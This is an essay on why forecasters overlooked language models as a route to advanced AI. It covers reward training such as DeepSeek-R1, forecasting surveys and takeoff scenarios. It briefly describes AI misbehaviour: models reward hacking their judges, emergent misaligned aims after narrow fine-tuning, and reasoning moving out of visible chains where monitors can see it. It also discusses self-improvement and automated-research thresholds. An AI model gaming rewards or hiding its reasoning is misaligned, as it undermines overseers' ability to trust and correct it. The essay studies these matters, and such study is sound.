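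But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will find the humanlike parts first. A rare feature can also matter a great deal, so a figure of under 1% doesn't show that the new parts are unimportant. The observation about 2025 is an impression from people who work for a company that sells these models. The strongest result in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares would be a feature or circuit that steers a model towards the same unfamiliar goal whichever character it plays. It would count against them if researchers repeatedly failed to find one using methods that had detected such goals when researchers planted them.

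### The premises of the alien-mind argument

In systems that learn from human text, humanlike dispositions have not taken more effort to build than simple, alien ones, at least as far as expression and behaviour go. This contradicts a premise of the classic forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. It is hard to see why anyone would have trained it to do that. Developers who want an assistant without emotional language have to train that language out, and Marks and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to portray someone who hides their feelings.

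The space of possible minds is as large as Yudkowsky said, and human minds occupy a tiny part of it. Bostrom's thesis that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal also holds. The insecure-code experiment lends it some support, since a little extra training changed the aims GPT-4o expressed while leaving it able to write code and hold a conversation.

No AI shares the evolutionary history that gave people their motives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky inferred that an AI would therefore lack those motives, but nobody has properly tested that inference. A model might acquire something like kindness or resentment from the writing of people who evolved to feel them, or it might learn only how such people behave. The two possibilities would look much the same as long as the model is rewarded for behaving well and people can correct it.

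## Training beyond imitation, 2024 to 2026

People often argue that a machine that copies humans can be only as good as the humans it copies. A chess pupil who reproduces a teacher's every move, for example, will also reproduce the blunders. If they are right, superhuman AI will require something other than imitation. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, made a version of this argument in *DeepSeek-R1*, writing that the human examples a model learns from "inherently capped" its performance.

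A language model trained purely to imitate people is limited to answers that somebody has written down, but that limit is higher than it sounds. The model copies a great many people, so it can know more than most specialists do about subjects outside their own field, such as more law than most chemists. It can also cancel out individual mistakes. If 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest scatter over a dozen wrong answers, a model that always gives the most common answer will get that question right every time.

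### When predicting text takes more skill than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the training task can require more than human-level ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists a number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the page could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them in a few seconds. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky granted that GPT models would fail to do this when the primes are large.

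He made the same point about scientific papers. Suppose the results section of a paper on a new blood pressure drug tested in rats begins "Compared with the controls, the treated rats had". The author looks at the data and writes "lower" or "similar". The model doesn't have the data, so it has to infer the probable result from the drug's chemistry, the dose and the design of the trial.

Say that half of such papers report an effect. A model that knows only this has an average loss of one bit on the word. A model that understands pharmacology well enough to pick the right word nine times in ten, and gives its pick a probability of 90%, has an average loss of

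−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Getting better at pharmacology therefore keeps lowering the model's loss even after the model surpasses the author, who may not have known how the trial would turn out.

However, a model can lower its loss more easily by predicting that an experiment found an effect, since journals prefer positive results, and this requires no knowledge of pharmacology. Experimental results also make up a tiny share of what people write. Yudkowsky shows that the pressure to improve does not stop at human level, but not how far a real network will get. One commenter objected that people face an open-ended prediction task too, since nobody perfectly predicts what their own eyes will see next. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, likewise argues that people are predictors in the same sense as language models, except that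 people predict what they will sense.

A model may learn to predict better than people without that ability ever appearing in its output. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She makes those mistakes on purpose when she plays him, though she may be much less prone to error than he is. He meant that a model that makes humanlike errors may still be smarter than a human. But the comparison also implies that a pretrained model will continue a weak student's essay with another weak paragraph, however much it has learned about the subject, so developers who want a better one have to train the model to produce it.

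### Rewarding answers that a program can check

From 2024, AI companies added a stage of training that rewards a model for being right, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. DeepSeek documented the method in detail. Its researchers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. From this they made R1-Zero, without giving it any worked solutions to copy in the new stage. The training repeats four steps:

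1. The computer gives the model a question with a checkable answer and tells it to write out its reasoning first.
2. The model makes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random.
3. A program marks each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, or runs computer code against a set of tests. An attempt also earns credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, but the program doesn't judge the reasoning itself.
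4. The computer adjusts the network so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely. It limits the size of each change.

Each update used 32 questions, and so 512 attempts. Over 10,400 updates, the model made about 5.3 million attempts.

The computer scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

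A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely to be repeated, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows the results when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, leaving out the credit for format.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
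| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | |

A success has the largest effect when the other 15 attempts fail, so the model learns most from a method that works on a problem it usually gets wrong. When all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, because this discarded the model's occasional mistakes.

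The model's solutions also became longer, and it more often checked its steps or tried another approach. In one solution, it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its work. Guo and colleagues took such passages as a sign that the model was developing its own strategies. But it probably drew on its pretraining text, which contained a lot of written reasoning in which people write "wait" and go back a step. The rewards may mainly have taught the model to do this more often and at more useful moments.

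### What happened to the readability of the reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. Nothing in its reward discouraged this.

DeepSeek made a second model, R1, partly to fix the problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the training alternated between imitation and rewards. R1 first imitated thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. It then received rewards for correct answers, plus a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In the third stage, it imitated about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own solutions. The last stage added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

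| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | Answers preferred to a reference model's (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after copying readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after rewards for reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after the 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

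After training on the readable examples, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was clearly worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Training with rewards then closed most of the gap. The language reward slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted in exchange for reasoning that people could follow.

A model's readable reasoning is useful only as long as the model does its thinking there. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

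### Why the rewards needed a pretrained model

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner. A network that writes random tokens would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will be right with 93% probability. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, that probability is about 1 in 60,000. Pretraining raises the model's chance of success from practically zero to a useful level. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning, and could therefore generate plausible solutions for the rewards to select from. Some web pages in its training text also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it had learned indirectly from other models as well as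 from people.

They concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, not more human-written solutions. This conclusion is about the later training and doesn't mean that the method would work without the earlier training on trillions of tokens.

The method also depends on the checker. No simple rule can tell whether an essay is good, so developers use another model as the judge. The model in training may then learn to get higher scores without writing better essays, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw signs of this when training went on too long, and used the judges' preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at tasks that a program can check, but see no settled way to extend the method to other tasks.

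### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted AI systems to rely much less on human examples. In a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argued that AI companies had used up most of the best human data, and that this data did not include theorems and technologies yet to be discovered. They proposed systems that would learn over months or years, mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

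Silver and Sutton wanted the rewards to come from results in the world, such as a person's resting heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a person's judgment of an action in advance. People who eat a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton also thought that a machine trained to reason like the people of an earlier century would inherit that century's mistaken physics, and would need to test its ideas against the world to correct the mistakes.

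R1's rewards depend on results, but each problem is a separate exercise, and the network stops changing when training ends. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that models lack "continual learning", the ability to keep learning after training. A person gets better at a new job every week, while a model with fixed weights has to rely on notes and whatever fits in its prompt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that this problem "is not as difficult as it seems".

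### Byrnes's case for a brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, even if they were also trained with rewards for checkable answers. He thinks they owe almost all their power to imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly, but only up to a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of system.

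Byrnes's main evidence for an alternative is the human brain. He regards the cortex, its wrinkled outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost blank. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Byrnes also points to how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not found.

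Byrnes accepts that people learn from one another but denies that they do it as language models do. A child who doesn't understand a remark asks about it instead of just learning to repeat it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to resemble DeepMind's AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo Zero), which climbed slowly to human level and then passed it with little extra work. He guesses that researchers could train a human-level brain-like AI on a single gaming graphics card.

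Other prominent researchers also doubt that language models are enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that the field will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". But the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

The brain shows that a better learning method is possible, but not that researchers will find it before language models have advanced much further, or that they would use it without imitation. If someone discovered a brain-like method tomorrow, developers would have an obvious reason to combine it with human text, since the text already exists and saves a great deal of learning.

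Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answers people who treat the need for a new design as a reason to relax. He applies the rule of thumb Lindy's Law, by which something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that something equally important replaces it within *t* years is roughly *t* / (9 + *t*), or 25% by 2029. The rule is crude, and it can't predict whether the next invention will be the one Byrnes has in mind. Alexander's stronger argument is that companies will look hard for a new design once the old one stops improving, and they will already have the computers to run it.

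### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time.

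Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents and ranks the proof as by far the most important from an AI up to then. That proof was surpassed little more than two months later, on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

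Nobody had written these proofs before, so they cannot be copies. This refutes the simple form of the ceiling argument, at least for systems that learn from rewards as well as text.

Human researchers helped OpenAI's agents produce their claimed solution to one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the agents took 88 hours, during which researchers passed key ideas from one team of agents to another. OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research, though it says it saw none of their work.

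Mathematics also suits this kind of training better than any other field. Lean can check a whole proof, as DeepSeek's program checked a final answer, and it rejects even plausible mistakes, however many proofs it checks. The Straits Times contrasts this with philosophy, ethics and creative writing, where developers struggle to define a right answer. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis may therefore be no better than a good human novelist at deciding how a novel should end.

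In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how long a good idea can stay undiscovered. He wrote that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that perhaps billions of dollars would not have either. The proof does not affect his argument about the brain, but it fits badly with his expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to Google. He could reply that Alpöge was still involved, and that his own test of general intelligence is harder. It requires founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

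He could also say that a model can find a new proof without thinking in a new way. Byrnes has proposed a more direct test, which neither side has run. Developers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask it to extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail, because each idea in the books depends on others that a network with fixed weights has had no chance to absorb. His critics think a model could write itself explanations that make the later ideas easier.

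### Whether engineered AI is returning

Training on checkable answers brings back much of what Bostrom expected from engineered AI. Developers choose a goal and write it as a rule, and the system searches for behaviour that satisfies the rule. His claim that simple goals are easier to build than human ones also applies again. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a harmless example of how a quality people value can suffer when the rule leaves it out.

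The systems still start from human text, however. Even if all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts had reached the maximum length, it would have generated about 0.2 trillion tokens during reward training, less than 1.5% of the number used in its pretraining. The proportion may be much larger in later models, and a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, as the rise in the AIME score shows. But reward training changed a model that could already do algebra, write English and set out a solution as people do. Lean itself began as a tool for human mathematicians.

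So far, developers seem to build the rest of their training on human text. The older forecasters were right that machines could surpass human performance by pursuing results. Their picture of an engineered mind would be more accurate if someone built a system that learned language and mathematics entirely from its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

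## Why forecasters overlooked the route

Most of the ingredients of a language model were available to anyone writing about machine minds in 2008. People had put huge amounts of text online, Shannon had had people guess the next letter of English text half a century earlier, and the Hutter Prize was already rewarding programs that compressed Wikipedia. There are at least six plausible explanations for why forecasters didn't combine these, and several may be partly true.

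Some of the evidence comes from people's memories of what they used to think, which they tend to revise once they know the outcome. Expert surveys from the time are a useful check because respondents can't change their answers afterward.

### How the lists were sorted

Most of the lists grouped routes by what someone would build, such as a program, a copied brain or an implant. This grouping puts a chess engine and a language model together as programs, and a forecaster could complete the list without asking what a learning machine would learn from.

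A poll from the period shows the same habit. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of about 550 experts invited, 170 responded, and they could choose any number of the 17 options.

| Option | Share who ticked it |
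|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |

Language models needed neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware together, but the poll had a separate box for each. If people's choices of neural networks and datasets were unrelated, only about 14% would have ticked both. The options included swarm intelligence, but none mentioned language or human writing. Müller and Bostrom called their options "an eclectic mix" and attached little importance to them, since the question was partly meant to get people thinking before they gave dates. That makes the omission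 stronger evidence that forecasters overlooked this route, because two well-informed people left it out when they had no theory to defend.

The poll also suggests that emulation owed its prominence to one group. Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% selected it, compared with none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The groups didn't differ significantly on the other options, so the leading researchers don't seem to have seen the role of data more clearly.

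Sorting can't be the whole explanation, however. Chalmers did sort machines by how their builders would make them, and even mentioned the environment a machine would learn from, but he didn't propose text as that environment. Anyone who had thought text was promising could also have easily added it to the list, and would have. The sorting therefore explains why nobody noticed the gap better than it explains how the gap arose.

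### Reading as a late achievement

Hanson expected machines to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary writing, and Lenat planned years of hand-coding before his system would learn by reading. Both assumed that a reader must already know a lot about the world to understand a sentence.

In *AI Took a Different Path Than I Expected* (2025), the blogger jdinkla describes having held the same assumption. In 2016 jdinkla wrote that universally intelligent agents did not look likely by 2025. At the time, jdinkla believed that meaning came first, with symbols standing for meanings, reasoning working on the symbols, and language expressing the results. Language models instead start with language, and any meaning or reasoning they have comes out of it.

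Müller and Bostrom summarise an older survey in which Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference when a machine would have an even chance of reaching three milestones. The participants answered 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They thus expected machines to pass for human in conversation only five years before doing Nobel-level research. GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, passed a five-minute version of the test about fifteen years early. The respondents may have had a much longer and harder test in mind, but forecasters who expected conversation to come so late had little reason to look for a machine that would begin with it.

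By 2016 this belief had weakened, at least among specialists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 352 of whom replied. Each estimated when a machine would be able to do tasks drawn at random from a list of 32. The table gives the year by which the respondents as a group saw an even chance of this.

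| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots still could not do this when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in the Python programming language | 2024 | Language models did it by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism checks | 2026 | Language models did it by about 2023 |
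| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Disputed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | AI systems proved far harder results in 2026 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove | 2059 | Partly done by 2026, mostly on problems that people had chosen |

The respondents expected machines to manage translation, telephone banking and answers to factual questions within about ten years, so they didn't think every language task required a complete mind. Their dates for simple code and school essays were only two or three years too late. They did worse on the order of tasks, expecting robots to fold laundry four years before machines could write a school essay. Anyone who expected machines to learn from text would have reversed the two. They also expected a machine-written best-seller 23 years after the essay,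 and publishable mathematics later still. Only 27 people answered the question about best-sellers, so the exact year means little.

Whether a machine has already written a best-seller depends on how much human help is allowed. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. In 20% of them, the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. One of these books sold 80,431 copies. As a group, they made up only 12.1% of sales around their launch, but their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026.

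The most popular novel that the software flagged was H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* (Will Oremus, *Is This What Comes After AI Slop?*, The Atlantic, 2026). It spent months on the *USA Today* best-seller list, and Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel. Wolfe denies that AI wrote any of it (*AI book witch hunt*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), and detection software makes mistakes. *When bots write books* (The Week, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a first novel that a Macmillan imprint had bought for more than $2 million. The deal collapsed over concerns about AI, though the novelist says he used it only for research. These cases make 2049 look much too late, since publishers and readers can no longer easily tell which successful novels a machine helped to write. However, none of them shows that a machine can write a best-seller alone.

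Reading may require understanding, but this can support the opposite forecast, that a program could gain understanding by learning from text. If a program cannot predict the next line of a detective story without working out who had a motive, training it to predict such lines will favour whatever helps it work out motives. Mahoney had drawn roughly this conclusion by 1999. Most of the other forecasters wrongly assumed that someone would have to supply the understanding before the program began to read.

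### Insight, data and the reputation of chatbots

Many people who thought about machine intelligence wanted an explanation of thought, and a machine that learned habits from a large body of text seemed unlikely to provide one. At AI@50, a 2006 conference attended by the surviving founders of the field, the organisers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. In that wording, understanding has to come first. Of the 89 people who answered, 6% thought people already understood enough and 21% thought people never would. In Müller and Bostrom's later poll, cognitive science, the study of how minds work, ranked first among the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence.

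Programs that talked had also embarrassed the field. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* retells how ELIZA fooled the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, and recalls the AI researcher Drew McDermott's complaint about colleagues who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. People who had learned these lessons would expect a fluent machine to be a trick. jdinkla remembers thinking in 2016 that mimicry "had always been toy-like and produced no practical results", which fairly described most chatbots at the time.

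This explanation fits Yudkowsky well, since he dismissed running large neural networks as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. It fits Hanson poorly, because he thought content mattered more than insight and cited Norvig on the power of data, but still missed the route. More than a third of the experts in the poll ticked large datasets, and a similar share ticked faster hardware.

Richard Sutton's failure to foresee what learning from text would do is even harder to explain by prejudice against data. He had long favoured general methods of search and learning over systems with human knowledge built in. In an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, he was pleased that the general methods had largely won, but surprised at how well neural networks handled language.

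Some researchers still expect advanced AI to depend on a key insight, even though the success of language models seemed to prove this view wrong. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once researchers find the right brain-like design, they might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to take it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. He may be right about the next kind of AI. The success of language models shows that developers could get a long way without such an insight, but it doesn't rule one out.

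### The warning against anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky and Bostrom taught their readers to distrust stories about AI in which a machine resembled a person. This was good advice about machines' motives, but it may also have made a forecast of chatty, apologetic, easily flattered machines seem like bad science fiction.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives some support to this explanation. In January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, he published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report that urged people to see advanced AI as a collection of services and not as a single agent with goals. In it, he treated the habit of picturing intelligence as a mind, even an abstract and perfectly rational one, as a leftover from biology. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler reviewed the report and found that much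 of it still held, but that language models had "diverged far from anything I’d anticipated". He found it strange that models with no biology and, in his view, no goals had been trained to model human thought and could play people of any temperament or culture.

However, the warning was about assuming, without reason, that a machine will feel as people do. It never applied to a machine deliberately trained on human behaviour. Bostrom explicitly exempted machines with a human template. When Cannell predicted humanlike AI in 2010, his critics mostly disputed that it would be safe, not that it would be humanlike. The explanation also fits the dates poorly, because Vinge left learning from text off his list in 1993, before Yudkowsky had written any of his warnings.

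The warning against anthropomorphism explains, at most, why the manner of language models was so surprising. It does little to explain why people failed to expect their abilities. The warning still shapes opinion. Quillette's essay, published well after ChatGPT came out, quotes a philosopher who calls anthropomorphism in AI "a form of hype and fallacy". The essay also describes ChatGPT as "a zombie librarian".

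### Whether copying people could lead anywhere

The forecasters mostly wanted to know how machines would come to exceed people. They may well have overlooked learning from human text because copying what people had already written seemed unlikely to produce abilities beyond theirs. Chalmers considered emulation less promising because he doubted that builders could extend it far beyond human level.

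But he included emulation on his list, and so did Bostrom, although it copies people much more closely than a language model does. Bostrom also included choosing between two embryos, although he expected only a small gain from it. A forecaster who counted these methods had no reason to exclude learning from text because it might lead only to human level. Müller and Bostrom's poll concerned a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, not a superhuman one, and imitation looks like an obvious way to build such a machine.

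A machine that imitated people and reached only human level could also help develop more capable AI. Drexler argued in a 2019 report that AI would speed up AI research without any single system having to rewrite itself, and by 2023 he could point to language models that produced training data for other language models. Bostrom had reasoned similarly about enhanced humans and better institutions, which he valued partly because they would help people develop the stronger routes to superintelligence. He could have given a machine trained on human text the same role.

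### How little evidence there was

Before 2018, no language model showed much sign of general ability. The best text predictors in Mahoney's tests were file compressors, and nobody had measured how neural networks' predictions improved across a wide range of network sizes. As noted in Quillette's essay, the paper that introduced the architecture behind GPT models appeared in 2017, three years after Bostrom's book. In 2014, the case for believing that text prediction would lead to chemistry answers and working code rested on an argument and some small results.

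Drexler's case shows how little the evidence had improved by the end of 2018. His report proposed that machines could learn what people approve and disapprove of from large collections of text and video, and use this to avoid monstrous plans. He cited machine translation as a system that draws on broad knowledge of the world while sticking to its task. But he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he thought machines might pick up humanlike skills by acting in humanlike environments. GPT-3 and its successors surprised him because a single model provided many services and had learned its skills, in his words, "without striving and acting".

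Weak results are a reason to give a route a low probability, but not to leave it out of a forecast. Forecasters didn't demand strong results from other routes. In 2014, no one had emulated a roundworm or carried out iterated embryo selection on people, yet Bostrom discussed both brain emulation and embryo selection at length.

Emulation did have one advantage over text prediction, because human brains already think, so a sufficiently faithful copy ought to think too, however long it takes to make. Embryo selection could likewise draw on a long record of animal breeding. Text prediction had no working example of this kind. Mahoney could argue that a perfect predictor would pass for a person, but no perfect predictor existed, and nothing showed how well an imperfect one would do. A careful writer could therefore easily pass over the idea.

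### What a forecaster could have known in 2008 and in 2014

In 2008, Shannon's work and the Hutter Prize were mixed in with hundreds of other ideas that also had clever advocates, and most of those came to nothing. The two look like obvious clues now that we know text prediction worked. A fair test of the forecasters is what someone could have written at the time without knowing which idea would win.

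In 2008 a careful forecaster could have known that prediction and compression are the same problem, that a good enough predictor could hold a conversation, and that the web held more text than anyone could read. But nobody had yet shown a learning method that made good use of so much text. Most of the profession was also far more pessimistic than the people writing lists. At AI@50, about four in five of the 123 survey respondents thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. So the most one could reasonably have asked for was a short entry saying that a machine might become broadly capable by learning to predict human writing, but that no one yet knew how to build the learner. Such an entry would have been no more speculative than much of what the lists included.

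By 2014 forecasters had more evidence. In 2012 a neural network trained on a large dataset with graphics chips had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A forecaster could easily have wondered what would happen if someone did the same with text, as Aaronson did. That could have justified raising the probability of this route, though not to near certainty. Forecasters could not have foreseen the transformer, the scaling laws or a model that picks up a task from its prompt.

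The logarithmic score that developers use to train language models can also score forecasts. When the route succeeded, a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance would have lost 3.3 bits, and one who had given it 1% would have lost 6.6. A forecaster could have been 90% sure that text prediction would fail and still have done well. It would be unfair to criticise Bostrom for not predicting that it would succeed.

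It is fairer to criticise the forecasters for not working out what would follow if learning from human text succeeded, since that required no evidence about neural networks. A writer in 2014 could have reasoned that a machine trained on human writing would know a great deal before it could act, would talk like the people it learned from, and could describe human values whether or not it shared them. Drexler reached part of the last conclusion before GPT-2 appeared, which suggests that others could have too.

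### Which explanations hold up

The lack of evidence best explains why almost no one expected the route to succeed. Sutton trusted learning, and Drexler rejected the picture of AI as a single mind, yet both were surprised. The lack of evidence accounts for their surprise and that of others who disagreed about nearly everything else, but no single supposed prejudice was common to all of them.

The belief that reading comes late best explains the route's absence from the lists. The belief appears in dated forecasts from 2009, and traces of it remain in the order of abilities that machine learning researchers gave in 2016, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Unlike the lack of evidence, it also explains why writers such as Hanson and Bostrom mentioned machines with access to libraries or the web but treated the text as something for an already capable machine to use.

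Distrust of mere data is the third strongest explanation, because it fits some forecasters closely and others hardly at all. The way people sorted the routes probably mattered less, although it made the omission harder to notice. Warnings against anthropomorphism help explain only why people were surprised by how language models talk. The focus on superhuman machines is the weakest explanation, since forecasters with that focus still listed brain emulation and embryo selection.

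This ranking relies on indirect evidence. People seldom record why they didn't think of something, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave reasons for rejecting the route in the works that contain their lists. If a draft or letter from the time showed that one of them had considered and rejected training a machine on human writing, the reasons given there would be stronger evidence than any of these inferences.

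## What the omission did to scenarios of takeoff and control

Leaving learning from human text off the lists affected what people prepared for. Before 2015, writers on the dangers of AI mostly pictured a machine that began with a goal and a clever design but knew almost nothing about people, whereas a language model begins with a great deal of knowledge about people and no clear goal. Some of the best-known older scenarios require the kind of machine those writers pictured, while others could also happen with a language model.

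### The seed AI in a small laboratory

Bostrom's seed AI, the program that improves its own design, gets better at finding improvements with each one it makes. In his 2014 book he expressed the speed of this process as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a fixed team of programmers adds 0.1 every week to a system whose ability starts at 1. After a year, its ability reaches 6.2. If the system does the work itself, its effort grows with its ability, so it gains 10% a week and reaches about 142. The numbers are invented and hold only if recalcitrance never rises.

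A few people could run such a project unnoticed only if most of the system's ability came from its program. Nobody can pretrain a leading language model on the ordinary personal computer that Bostrom thought might in principle be enough for a seed AI. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on the 21 trillion tokens that Hoffmann's result calls for, would need about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second would take 40,000 years. To finish within a year, a team would need 40,000 such cards and a building and power supply to run them.

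Spending on this scale attracts attention. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing. Better methods may lower the cost of a given model, but large companies can use them too.

In Yudkowsky's version of the scenario, the leading project pulls ahead because of insights that only it has. Language model developers, however, train their models on much the same books and web pages, so a well-funded newcomer starts with most of the material the leader used. That makes it easier for rivals to stay close behind.

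A lead of a few months would be short in a takeoff lasting years but plenty in one lasting hours, so close competition doesn't refute foom by itself. The pace of progress so far is better evidence against it. Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Alpöge and Claude did prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reported, but that was more than six years after GPT-3, and there is still no sign that AI has started building such a ring.

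People who still expect something like foom can reply that progress has been fast at times. One pointed out in an online discussion that the best available language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two separate systems based on them reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is fast, but eight months is still much longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

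Self-improvement is the part of the scenario that still holds. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

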